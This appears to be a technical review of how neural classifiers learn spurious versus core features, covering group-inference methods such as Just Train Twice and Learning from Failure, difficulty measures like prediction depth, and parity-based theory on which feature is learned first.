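# Benchmarks where core features are easier to learn than spurious cues

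## How early mistakes are used to find minority groups

A spurious correlation is a pattern that accompanies the right answer in a classifier's training data but not in general. If nearly every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass, a neural network can score well by recognising grass, but it will then misclassify a cow on a beach. The core feature is what the designers want the classifier to use, in this case the animal. The spurious feature, or shortcut, is the grass, which merely accompanies the label. Training examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label form the majority, the rest form the minority, and the majority's share of the training data is the correlation strength.

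Researchers who know which training examples belong to the minority can give those examples more weight. They usually don't know, because labelling every image for its background as well as its content costs money, and because someone must first suspect that the background matters. Since 2020, researchers have developed a family of methods meant to work without such labels. They train a first network and use the examples it gets wrong early in training as a stand-in for the minority.

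Inferring minority groups from early mistakes works if the network learns the spurious cue before the core feature, as it does on some datasets. On others, the core feature is as easy to learn or easier, so early mistakes are mostly on examples that are hard for an unrelated reason, such as an odd pose or a wrong label.

### Waterbirds and the other standard datasets

Much of this work uses the Waterbirds dataset. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear in front of a forest, so a model can use the background as a shortcut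 instead of the core feature, which is the bird.

A group is a combination of a label with a value of the spurious feature, so Waterbirds has four. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) gives these training counts:

| Group | Images | Share of training data | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | majority |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | majority |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | minority |
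| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | minority |

Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses the network's parameters to minimise the average loss over all training examples. Fifty-six images out of 4,795 have little effect on that average, so the field usually reports worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy over all the groups. The ERM network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence on Waterbirds classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in its worst group.

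They also stopped training a network after one pass through the data, which is more relevant to early mistakes. Average test accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, was 93.8%, while worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. Class imbalance alone cannot explain these figures, because a network that labeled every image a landbird would have averaged only 77%. At that stage, the network was relying largely on the background.

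The other standard datasets have the same structure with different contents:

- CelebA consists of 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, with blond hair as the target and gender as the spurious feature.
- MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second, with negation words such as "never" as a shortcut to "contradicts".
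- CivilComments consists of online comments to sort into toxic and non-toxic, with mentions of a demographic identity as the spurious feature.
- Colored MNIST consists of handwritten digits in colours that go with the label.

Two of these datasets, CelebA and Colored MNIST, need caveats. CelebA does not divide well into a large majority and a small minority, because 98% of the men in the training set are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women. Its smallest group, blond men, has 1,387 images. The name Colored MNIST covers several datasets. Some versions pair ten digits with ten colours. A common benchmark version has 25% label noise by construction, according to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), so even a model that identified every digit correctly from its shape would disagree with a quarter of the labels.

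### Just Train Twice

The simplest of the methods is Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in *Just Train Twice* (2021). It has four steps.

1. Train a first network, the identification model, on the whole training set by ERM, and stop after T steps.
2. Run that network over the same training set and collect every example it misclassifies. This collection is the error set, E.
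3. Build a new training set that contains each example of E λ_up times and every other example once.
4. Train the final network on the new set, again by ERM.

Chen, Kruengkrai and Yamagishi (2022), in *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities*, write out the objective of the last step. With ℓ for the loss on one example, it is

J(θ, E) = (1 / N_up) × [ λ_up × (sum of ℓ over E) + (sum of ℓ over the rest) ],

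where θ stands for the network's parameters and N_up is the size of the training set after the copying, that is, N + (λ_up − 1)|E| for an original set of N examples. Some arithmetic on Waterbirds gives a feel for the factor. If the error set contained exactly the 240 minority images and nothing else, a λ_up of 19 would give them the same total weight as the 4,555 majority images. If the error set also held a few hundred majority images, those would get the same nineteenfold boost.

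JTT's error set depends on when the first network stops training. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), the set approaches the whole training set if T, the number of epochs that network trains for, is too small, and the empty set if T is too large. The Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence classified every training image correctly, so it would have left JTT with no examples to upweight.

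Liu and colleagues therefore tune T and λ_up, along with the learning rate and regularisation strength, to minimise the final network's worst-group error on a validation set. This means JTT needs group labels for the validation examples, though not for the training examples. The search over T can find a good stopping point only if the network's mistakes fall mainly on the minority at some stage of training.

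Some methods try to make that moment longer or cleaner. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) adds a trainable auxiliary variable for each training example during the first stage. The network can then lower its loss on a difficult example by adjusting that variable instead of learning the example properly. This further slows learning on difficult examples, so more of them appear in the error set once the variables are removed. These examples may or may not belong to minority groups.

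### Learning from Failure

Nam and colleagues published *Learning from Failure* (2020) a year before JTT. Their method, LfF, trains a deliberately biased network, f_B, alongside a debiased one, f_D, which gives more weight to examples that are difficult for f_B. LfF does not sharply divide examples into mistakes and correct answers, and it has no separate stopping time for the biased network.

To keep f_B biased, LfF replaces its loss. Let p be the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The usual cross-entropy loss is CE = −log p. The generalised cross-entropy loss is

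GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

with q a number above 0 and at most 1. As q shrinks towards 0, GCE turns into ordinary cross-entropy. Differentiating shows what it does for larger q:

gradient of GCE = p^q × gradient of CE.

Each example's gradient is thus multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, an example on which the network already has p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its gradient, while one at p = 0.1 keeps 20%. The first rule the network learns raises p on the examples that follow it. Those examples then dominate the gradient, which strengthens the rule further.

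The debiased network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each example weighted by

W = CE_B / (CE_B + CE_D),

where CE_B and CE_D are the two networks' losses on that example. Take a landbird on water, to which f_B gives p = 0.05 and f_D gives p = 0.6. The losses are about 3.0 and 0.51, and W comes to 0.85. For a landbird on land with p = 0.98 under f_B and 0.8 under f_D, W is 0.08. An example that both networks find equally hard gets 0.5.

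In *Signal Is Harder To Learn Than Bias*, Vandenhirtz, Manduchi and colleagues (2023) point out that, in practice, LfF stabilises the formula by first smoothing each loss with a moving average and dividing it by the largest loss in its class. They find that these steps cause distortion and propose the simpler weight (1 − p_B)^q, where p_B is the probability that f_B assigns to the correct label.

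LfF uses GCE to amplify the first rule the network learns, whether that rule relies on the background or the bird. If the network learned the core feature first, f_B would become a decent classifier, and f_D's training would emphasize the examples that are hard for such a classifier. Nam and colleagues were aware of this dependence. They call a spurious correlation malignant if it lowers accuracy on balanced test data and benign if it does not. They found the early gap between majority and minority losses only for malignant correlations, and the gap vanished when they swapped the task and the bias.

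### Two relatives: EIIL and SPARE

Some methods use the first network's behaviour differently. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), or EIIL, takes a fixed reference model and searches for the split of the training data into "environments" that makes the model violate invariance most. Roughly, this means that the same prediction goes with different label frequencies in different environments. A second stage then trains a classifier to rely only on patterns that hold in every environment. SPARE, from Yang and colleagues in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), clusters the network's outputs within each class during the first epochs, because one cluster is expected to follow the shortcut. It then samples examples according to cluster size, so that small clusters carry about as much weight as large ones.

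### The assumption they share

These papers state their assumptions fairly openly. Nam and colleagues write that "Malignant bias is learned first." According to *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance*, JTT's premise is that ERM "tends to first fit easy-to-learn groups with spurious correlations". *Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) makes a more causal claim, that ERM's errors happen "because of a reliance on the nuisance", meaning the shortcut. SPARE's condition is about the features themselves, with a spurious feature dominating the early output if its noise is low relative to its signal.

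How much the assumption buys depends on how nearly it holds. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) proves that the error set over-represents the minority, starting from a stylised first network that predicts the shortcut's value except with a small probability ε. With two classes, such a network errs on a majority example with probability ε and on a minority example with probability 1 − ε. If π is the minority's share of the training data, Bayes' theorem gives

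P(minority | mistake) = π(1 − ε) / [ π(1 − ε) + (1 − π)ε ].

If minority examples make up π = 5% of the training data, about the figure for Waterbirds, they account for 84% of the mistakes when ε = 1%, half when ε = 5%, and 17% when ε = 20%. The minority's enrichment, which is its share of the error set divided by its share of the training data, is about 17, 10 and 3.5 in these cases. Enrichment falls quickly because the majority is so much larger that even a modest error rate there produces most of the mistakes. This happens at ε = 20%, although the network still follows the shortcut four times out of five.

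The theorem takes the early reliance on the shortcut as given. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive it from a condition on the data. They write β_s and β_c for the strengths of the spurious and core features and α for the correlation strength, and they work in an idealised regime in which a very wide network trains almost like a linear model. Suppose that

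β_s × (2α − 1) > β_c.

If the shortcut is strong enough relative to the core feature, there is an initial stretch of training in which the expected loss is below log 2, the loss from random guessing, on every majority example and above it on every minority example. The shortcut must be about 1.1 times as strong as the core feature at α = 0.95, and five times as strong at α = 0.6. The assumption therefore seems best treated as a claim about a particular pair of features at a particular correlation strength, and it can be false.

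Liu and colleagues left open the question of why models whose training stops early "latch onto" the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) partly answer this in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. In their setup, the label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of two input coordinates, so neither is informative alone, while the shortcut is a third coordinate that usually equals the label. They prove that stochastic gradient descent on a two-layer network learns the shortcut first and exponentially fast. By the end of the run they analyse, accuracy is close to 100% on the majority and close to 0% on the minority.

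The full proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the number of input coordinates grows. More importantly, LaBonte and Muthukumar chose a shortcut that is simpler than the core feature, so their theorem explains why a network prefers the simpler of two such features but cannot establish that shortcuts in real datasets are simpler than core features.

### Three orders of learning

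In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) object that JTT, LfF and similar methods assume the network learns the shortcut in one phase and the core feature in a later, clearly separate phase. They argue that the two phases are often not separate. The network could also learn the core feature first, so there are three cases to distinguish: shortcut first, core feature first, and no clear separation.

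JTT is designed for the shortcut-first case, in which the network learns the spurious feature well before the core feature. For a while the network's predictions follow the shortcut, so an example it misclassifies early should be one where the shortcut points to the wrong label.

When the network learns the core feature and the shortcut at overlapping times, it never relies on the shortcut alone. It still tends to learn minority examples later, because their shortcut suggests the wrong label. But it classifies minority examples with an easy core feature correctly early on, while still misclassifying majority examples with a confusing shortcut and a hard core feature. An early mistake is therefore only weak evidence that an example belongs to a minority group.

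When the core feature is easier to learn than the spurious one, the network learns it first, so a clearly visible bird is easy to classify on any background. Early mistakes should then be examples whose core feature is hard to make out, rare kinds of example, and mislabeled examples. These should make up roughly the same proportion of the majority as of the minority.

Some invented error rates, again with a 5% minority, show how differently the error set would look:

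| Order | Early error rate, majority | Early error rate, minority | Minority share of error set | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-first | 2% | 95% | 71% | 14 |
| Overlapping | 10% | 40% | 17% | 3.5 |
| Core-first | 8% | 8% | 5% | 1 |

With an enrichment of 1, JTT's second stage multiplies hard examples and leaves the balance between majority and minority where it was.

The orders describe timing, whereas "benign" and "malignant" describe the damage at the end, and the two need not match perfectly. According to *Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations* (2022), a bias is malignant only if it is easier to learn than the target and correlates strongly enough with it. In the paper's experiments with coloured digits, which varied only how often colours and shapes appeared together, networks identified the digit almost perfectly at weaker correlations. When colour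 matched the label in 99.9% of examples, accuracy on the digit fell to 10%, no better than guessing.

The order in which features are learned is also distinct from their predictivity, meaning how often a feature on its own gives the right training label. "Environment Inference for Invariant Learning" (EIIL) varied the label noise in Colored MNIST and found that its method failed once the noise dropped below 10%. At that point shape predicts the label better than colour does, ERM already performs well, and the reference model no longer provides a colour-based split. This result is about predictivity, and though it may hint at the order of learning, it doesn't measure which feature the network learned first.

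The same caution applies to a comparison by Vandenhirtz and colleagues on the ten-colour version. When minority examples made up 0.5% of the training data, LfF reached 60.4% accuracy on balanced test data, against 43.7% for ordinary training. When they made up 20%, LfF reached only 70.2%, against 94.9% for ordinary training. They conclude that the shortcut was probably not the easier feature at 20%. This is plausible, but final accuracy does not show whether the model learned the core feature first or learned both features over the same period.

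Wrong labels make the error set a less reliable guide to minority groups, whether the model learns core or spurious features first. Chen and colleagues ran JTT on MultiNLI and on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, and flagged training examples that lay unusually far from the rest of their class in the network's internal representation. On FEVER, they found 24 annotation errors in a sample of 100 flagged examples and 1 in 100 unflagged ones. On MultiNLI, they found 10 among the flagged examples and 4 among the unflagged ones. Dropping the flagged examples from the error set raised JTT's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 75.5% to 77.3% and made no real difference on FEVER. Waterbirds also contains mislabelled images.

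Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, avoids relying on early training by blurring each training image and checking whether a fully trained network changes its prediction. Kumar's reasoning is that the network classifies majority examples by a shared rule but memorises minority examples one by one, so its predictions on minority examples change more easily. On Waterbirds, the blur flipped the predictions for about 70% of minority examples and at most 7% of each majority group. Retraining with the flagged examples rebalanced raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, with no group labels at any stage. Using a fully trained network avoids the timing problem, but the method still needs the shared rule to be the shortcut. A heavy blur also destroys fine detail while keeping colour and coarse structure, which suits a dataset whose shortcut is a background. Kumar has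 tested the method only on Waterbirds, with a single random seed.

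## What "easier to learn" means and how it is measured

JTT and its relatives need the shortcut to be easier to learn than the core feature, but researchers use "easier" in three ways. Some mean that the feature predicts the training labels well. Others mean that a network learns it quickly when no other feature is informative, or that a network relies on it when a competing feature is present. These properties often occur together, but experiments can separate them.

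### Predictivity, speed and use

Wolnitza and Dellen (2019), in *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue*, built images that contain two cues to the same three classes. One cue is the arrangement of 27 pixels, which are spread evenly in the first class, bunched in the centre in the second and bunched in a corner in the third. The other is the combination of three small plus signs and crosses. Either cue is enough to classify an image.

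Networks trained on the scatter alone converged after 95 epochs on average, while those trained on the symbols alone took 849. Wolnitza and Dellen then trained networks on both cues, which were equally predictive, and tested them on images containing only one. A typical network scored 96.2% on the scatter and 33.3% on the symbols, which is chance level for three classes, so it had used the cue it could learn faster.

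Next, they made the scatter indicate the wrong label in 23% of the images. The same kind of network now scored 85.0% on the symbols and 77.4% on the scatter. The symbols were no simpler than before, but the scatter no longer predicted the label well enough. These runs converged after about 70 epochs, compared with 849 for networks trained on the symbols alone. The comparison is loose, because the symbol-only networks went on to reach 100% accuracy. Still, the time a network needs to fit a feature alone seems to predict poorly when the network will start to use that feature in joint training.

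*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) tests how a feature's predictivity and ease of learning affect whether a network relies on it. Each input is a string of 32 binary digits. The first 16 encode an easy feature that a single linear layer can extract, and the other 16 encode a hard one that requires an XOR. The hard feature always agreed with the label 90% of the time, while the easy feature's agreement varied from 50% to 100%. When the easy feature was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. By the time the easy feature's agreement reached 80%, the network relied on it more, even though the hard feature was still more predictive.

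Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this kind of ease "availability". They generated datasets in which predictivity and availability vary separately, and found that some changes to the availability of features in naturalistic images made models rely more on shortcuts. However, they define the shortcut as the more available but less predictive feature and the core feature as the reverse, which excludes cases where the core feature is both more available and more predictive. Their work therefore explains how networks trade off predictivity and availability, but it can't be used to estimate how often the core feature is harder to learn.

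*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) varies how predictive a cue is without changing the cue itself. The experiment uses reinforcement learning to train AI agents when to call a tool. A cue in the prompt accompanied the search tool in a varying share of the training examples. When that share was 80% or more, the agents ran needless searches on mathematics problems that contained the cue, but they largely stopped when it was 70% or less. The cue was presumably just as easy to spot at 70% as at 80%, so ease alone did not determine whether the agents used it. We don't yet know whether the same threshold holds for other cues.

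Predictivity sounds like the simplest of the three to measure, since one could just count how often a feature agrees with the label. That requires someone to label the feature, and images don't come with a column for "background". Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, estimate it from the pixels instead. Their measure is the information about the label Y that the background B holds and the foreground F lacks:

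Uni(Y : B | F) = min over Q of I_Q(Y ; B | F).

Here I_Q is conditional mutual information, and Q ranges over all joint distributions that preserve the observed relation between Y and B and between Y and F. When the groups in Waterbirds were balanced, the estimate fell from 0.167 to 0.0001 and worst-group accuracy rose from 29.8% to 86.6%.

The first number, the background's unique information, should be zero if the bird fully determines the label, because the background then adds nothing once the bird is known. The estimate is higher, probably because Halder and colleagues first compress each foreground and background into one of a few clusters, which preserve the kind of bird poorly. If so, their number partly measures how easily a simple procedure can extract each feature, which is closer to ease of learning than to predictivity. The method also needs a person to separate the core pixels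 from the spurious ones beforehand.

### Core, spurious and decoded correlation

Wolnitza and Dellen tested whether a network used a cue by deleting it. But accuracy can change because the image looks unfamiliar, not only because a cue the network uses is missing. Their symbol-trained network scored 100% on images with symbols only, but 67.9% on images that also contained the scatter, a cue it had never seen. It is safer to keep both features in every test image and break the correlation between them.

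Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, compared several cues at once. In their training data, all the cues agreed perfectly, so a network could classify the images correctly using any one of them. In the test data, the cues varied independently. For each cue, they computed the share of test images on which the network's prediction matched the class that the cue indicated. With L classes, a network that follows one cue completely scores 100% on that cue and 1/L on every other.

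On simple drawn shapes with three classes, colour scored close to 100% in all three architectures tested. When colour was left out, scale took its place. On photographs of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, but these three did not account for the networks' near-perfect accuracy on images where all the cues agreed. The networks were probably also using something that nobody had labelled, and a test of this kind covers only the features its designers list.

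To find the order of learning, researchers must repeat such a test during training. Qiu and colleagues do so with two quantities. Let h(x) be the network's output, whose sign gives its prediction, and let f_c(x) and f_s(x) be the core and spurious features, each equal to +1 or −1. Then

core correlation = E[ f_c(x) × sgn(h(x)) ],
spurious correlation = E[ f_s(x) × sgn(h(x)) ],

where E is the average over data with balanced groups. A network that follows only the shortcut has a spurious correlation of 1 and a core correlation of 0. A core correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 80% accuracy on the balanced data, since accuracy is (1 + correlation)/2.

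Plotting the core and spurious correlations against training time shows the order in which the network learns the two features, and is more direct evidence of that order than final accuracy. If the network learns the spurious feature first, the spurious correlation rises sharply while the core correlation stays near zero. If the learning overlaps, both correlations rise together for a while. If the network learns the core feature first, the core correlation should climb early, without a large spurious peak before it.

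A low core correlation may mean that the network hasn't learned the core feature, or that its inner layers compute the feature but the last layer gives it little weight. Decoded correlation distinguishes between the two. Qiu and colleagues freeze everything except the last layer, refit that layer by logistic regression on balanced data to predict one of the features, and measure the correlation again. Refitting for the core feature helped most early in training, so at that stage the inner layers held more of the core feature than the network's predictions reflected. When the correlation strength was high, the shortcut stayed decodable long after the network had learned the core feature, but it faded at a strength of about 0.6.

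Error-based group inference depends on the network's predictions, so the ordinary correlations are the relevant ones for judging whether an error set will be useful. A network could represent the bird well after one epoch and still misclassify every landbird on water.

Decoded correlation also needs a baseline, because some features are readable before any training. Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, a standard image network. Shape was less decodable, and texture the least. When they trained networks on data where two of these features predicted the label equally well, the networks favoured features in the same order. Decoding from an untrained network is therefore a low-compute way to guess which feature a trained network will favour. In some cases, the less favoured feature became less decodable than before training.

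### Prediction depth

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) introduced prediction depth, which measures how many layers of a trained network an example must pass through before its classification is settled. Prediction depth requires only the ordinary training labels, whereas the correlations require labels for both the core and the spurious feature.

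The procedure starts by recording how the network represents every training example at the input, after selected layers and at the final output. At each of these points, a nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the 30 training examples whose representations are closest to that of the example x and takes their majority label. Write kNN_j(x) for the result at layer j, and ŷ(x) for the network's final prediction. The prediction depth is

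PD(x) = min { l : kNN_j(x) = ŷ(x) for every j ≥ l }.

Suppose the network classifies an image as a landbird, and the neighbours' votes from layer 0 to layer 5 are waterbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, landbird, landbird. The prediction depth is 4. The agreement at layer 2 doesn't count because the vote changes back to waterbird at layer 3. An image whose neighbours agree with the final prediction from the raw pixels onwards has depth 0.

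Depth is measured in a trained network, so it doesn't directly show the order in which examples are learned. To connect the two, Baldock and colleagues recorded the training step after which the network's prediction for each example stopped changing. They trained 250 networks on each of four image datasets and found that examples with smaller depths were learned earlier on average. They also gave 40% of the training images in one dataset random labels. Early in training, the network assigned the mislabelled images to their original classes, and so did the nearest-neighbour classifiers in its early layers. The predictions shifted towards the wrong labels later in training and in later layers.

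The measure is still in use. *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) builds it into a visual tool for inspecting hard images and uses approximate neighbour search to make it fast enough.

Prediction depth belongs to an example, whereas the question here is about features. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, bridge the gap by using measures like depth to say how difficult a feature is. They call a spurious feature harmful if it is easier to learn than the core feature for a given model and dataset, and benign if it is harder. In symbols, with d for difficulty, M for the model and D for the dataset, a spurious feature s is harmful relative to a core feature c when

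d(s; M, D) < d(c; M, D).

Nam and colleagues instead define benign bias by the damage to accuracy, so an easy shortcut with a weak correlation could be harmful by Murali's definition and benign by Nam's.

### The same feature in a different model

Murali and colleagues include the model in their definition because the same cue can be harmful to one model and harmless to another, even when the images and labels are identical. Their example is a white patch whose position in the image correlates with the label. The patch can be harmful to a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary fully connected network, because the network can detect its position from a few pixels. It is harmless to a Deep Sets model, which treats its input as an unordered collection and so cannot tell where the patch is.

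Many papers define ease without reference to a model. Qiu and colleagues point out that these definitions differ widely, with some counting the straight segments needed to separate the classes and others reducing each feature to a single bit and varying the noise on it. Scimeca and colleagues use Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of the shortest description of a cue. Researchers can use such definitions to predict what a network will do, but they have to measure the network to confirm the prediction.

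How much the choice of model matters depends on the features. An obvious cue such as colour may be easy for almost any network, but when two features are close in difficulty, which one is easier could depend on the model. Scimeca and colleagues found much the same ranking of cues in a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, and it held across ten random initialisations. Baldock and colleagues found that prediction depths agree more closely between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional and a fully connected one. Differences between models can be large for single images. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) could distinguish two families of convolutional network using the difficulty scores of just eight images.

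Pretraining can change the ranking too. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, tested this on RoBERTa, a language model. They pretrained twelve versions, each on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. They then fine-tuned each model on sentences whose labels fitted two rules equally well. One rule was linguistic, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and the other was superficial, such as whether the sentence contains "the". Finally, they tested each model on sentences where the two rules gave different labels, to see which rule it followed.

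Control tasks with only one possible rule showed that even models with little pretraining could represent the linguistic features. But when both rules were possible, those models tended to adopt the superficial one, and only the public version chose the linguistic rule with some regularity. Warstadt and colleagues also replaced between 0.1% and 1% of the training sentences with ones that contradicted the superficial rule. Models with more pretraining generally needed fewer of these sentences to switch to the linguistic rule. This report calls such sentences minority examples, so the number of minority examples a model needs before it uses the core feature depends on what it learned beforehand.

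In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) measured how extractable a feature was from a pretrained language model and how often it occurred with the label during fine-tuning. Together, these measurements helped predict how much the feature influenced the fine-tuned model's decisions. Extractability is the measure of ease here, and because it is a property of the pretrained model, it can differ in newer models.

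Neither study tracked which feature the models learned first during fine-tuning. But if pretraining can make a model favour the core feature, a pretrained network may not learn the shortcut first, even on a dataset where a network trained from scratch does.

### What can be measured without group labels

Prediction depth needs no group labels, so one can compute it for a new dataset and look at its distribution. Murali and colleagues treat a peak in the early layers as a warning sign, because it means the network settles on a prediction for many examples early, using something very simple that could be a shortcut.

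The easy feature could also be the core feature. Of the four datasets that Baldock and colleagues examined, Fashion MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, had the lowest average depth. Nobody planted a shortcut in it, and the outline of a shoe or a shirt is a reasonable thing for a classifier to use. An early peak therefore shows that an easy feature exists and which examples contain it, but someone must look at those examples to decide whether the feature is legitimate.

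Hard examples are also difficult to interpret. Baldock and colleagues computed each image's depth twice, once when it was in the training set and once when it was held out. Some images had a low depth when held out but a high depth in training, because the network quickly took them for another class and struggled to connect them with their labelled class. These included mislabelled images, as well as birds in flight against a blue sky, which the network took for aeroplanes. If the sky is a shortcut to "aeroplane", such birds are minority examples, but they show the same depth pattern as labelling errors. Unclear photographs and rare subtypes had high depths both times.

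Switching to another measure of difficulty seems unlikely to help. Kwok and colleagues compared scores based on loss, accuracy, margins, gradients and forgetting, and found that a single component explained most of the variation among them. The scores were also noisy. When they averaged each score over five training runs and split the dataset into an easier and a harder half, repeating the process with five new runs moved 5% to 20% of the examples to the other half. JTT splits its data using only one run. These results come from CIFAR-10, an image dataset with no planted shortcut, so the share of examples that move may differ on Waterbirds, where a strong shortcut could separate the groups more cleanly.

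Fazla and Hashemi try to avoid this problem by giving each example two scores, one for the difficulty of the spurious feature and one for that of the core feature. They train a first network with weights that favour examples that are already easy for it, which pushes it further towards whatever it learned first. They then freeze it and add its log-probabilities to the output of a second network during training, so that the second network gains little by learning the same thing. Each network's accumulated loss on an example gives one of the two scores.

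These names fit the results on Waterbirds. Fazla and Hashemi cut the birds out of their backgrounds and found that, for landbirds on land, the network's response to the background alone settled much faster than its response to the bird alone. If the network learned the bird first, the names of the two scores would presumably be swapped, and the procedure would not detect the mistake.

A theorem about fine-tuned language models makes this kind of dependence explicit. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) splits the fine-tuning loss into a part for the task T and a part for a spurious factor S that accompanies it, such as a persona:

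loss ≈ E[ −log p(T) ] + E[ −log p(S | T) ].

If S and T are nearly unrelated in the pretrained model, their pairing in the new data is surprising, and the second term produces large gradients that identify the spurious factor without labels. The proof assumes that the pairing is surprising and that the task is sufficiently complex. A task that is simple for the model violates the second assumption, and on such a task one would also expect the model to learn the core feature first.

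## When theory predicts that the core feature comes first

Most theorems about shortcuts explain why a network learns them first. Each assumes a condition, usually that the shortcut is simpler, stronger or less noisy than the core feature. The cases where that condition fails give a rough idea of when a network should learn the core feature first. Theorists have seldom worked out those cases, so most of the core-first conditions below are inferences from their formulas for shortcut-first learning.

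### Parities and staircases

Qiu and colleagues replace images with strings of n numbers, each +1 or −1, because nobody can say exactly how complex "bird" is compared with "lake". The core feature is a function of c of these numbers, the spurious feature is a function of s others, and the rest are noise. The label always equals the core feature. The two features agree on a training example with probability λ, so λ is the correlation strength, and at λ = ½ the spurious feature is uninformative.

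They use two kinds of function. A parity of degree d multiplies d coordinates together:

parity(x) = x_1 × x_2 × … × x_d.

The XOR in LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem is a parity of degree 2, up to a sign. Parities are hard to learn because someone who knows all but one of the d coordinates in a degree-d parity can still only guess its value.

A staircase of degree d is +1 if

x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 + … + x_1x_2…x_d ≥ 0

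and −1 otherwise. Here x_1 alone is already informative, x_1x_2 adds a little more, and a network can climb from one term to the next. The cost of learning a parity grows exponentially with its degree, while the cost of learning a staircase grows only polynomially. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases the better model of real data, partly because the loss curves look more alike.

For both functions, features of higher degree are harder to learn. Qiu and colleagues study shortcuts that are simpler than the core feature or nearly as complex, but one can also evaluate their formulas for shortcuts that are harder than the core feature.

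### The first gradient step

The analysis starts with an untrained two-layer network and calculates how much the first step of gradient descent changes the weight on each coordinate. Take a neuron whose weights all equal 1. It is active when most of the coordinates are +1, so the change in its weight on coordinate j depends on the average of y × x_j over inputs with mostly +1s, where the label y is the product of the c core coordinates. Multiplying y by x_j leaves a parity of c − 1 coordinates if j is a core coordinate, because x_j cancels, and a parity of c + 1 coordinates if j is noise.

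The push therefore depends on how well parities of different sizes agree with a majority vote. Write ξ_k for the correlation between a majority vote of all n coordinates and a parity of k of them. Leaving out a common minus sign, the gaps between the gradient on a relevant coordinate and the gradient on a noise coordinate are

core gap = ½ × (ξ_{c−1} − ξ_{c+1}),
spurious gap = (λ − ½) × (ξ_{s−1} − ξ_{s+1}).

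The coefficients differ because the core parity gives the right label on every example. The spurious parity gives the wrong label on minority examples, so they cancel part of what the majority contributes.

The size of ξ_k shrinks roughly as n^(−(k−1)/2). Putting this into the two gaps gives a ratio that Qiu and colleagues do not write down but that follows from their lemma:

spurious gap / core gap ≈ (2λ − 1) × n^((c−s)/2).

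The shortcut gets the stronger initial push if the ratio is above 1, and the core feature gets it if the ratio is below 1. For λ = 0.9 and n = 20:

| Degrees | Approximate ratio | Stronger initial push |
|---|---|---|
| Core higher by 2 | 16 | shortcut |
| Equal | 0.8 | core feature |
| Core lower by 2 | 0.04 | core feature |

When the two features have equal degree, the core feature leads for every λ below 1 because it predicts the label better. This lead is small, and a modest difference in degree can reverse it. If the core feature's degree is higher by 2, the core feature leads only when λ is below about 0.525.

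The approximation is good at predicting which feature leads but poor at predicting by how much. The correlations ξ_k have a known exact formula, evaluated here at n = 21 because the proof needs an odd number of coordinates. With λ = 0.9, the exact ratio is 13.6 for a shortcut of degree 2 and a core feature of degree 4, and 4.0 for degrees 4 and 6. For degrees 4 and 10, which Qiu and colleagues use in several experiments, the approximation gives a ratio of about 7,400, while the exact formula gives about 16.

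A larger initial gradient doesn't prove that the network learns the feature first. Qiu and colleagues also prove a theorem about layer-wise training, a modified procedure that takes one gradient step on the first layer, sets the weights with small gradients to zero, and then trains only the second layer. If c is much larger than s, this procedure learns the shortcut. The proof relies on picking out the coordinates with the largest gradients, so it could probably be adapted to show that the network learns the core feature when the shortcut has a much higher degree, but they don't prove this.

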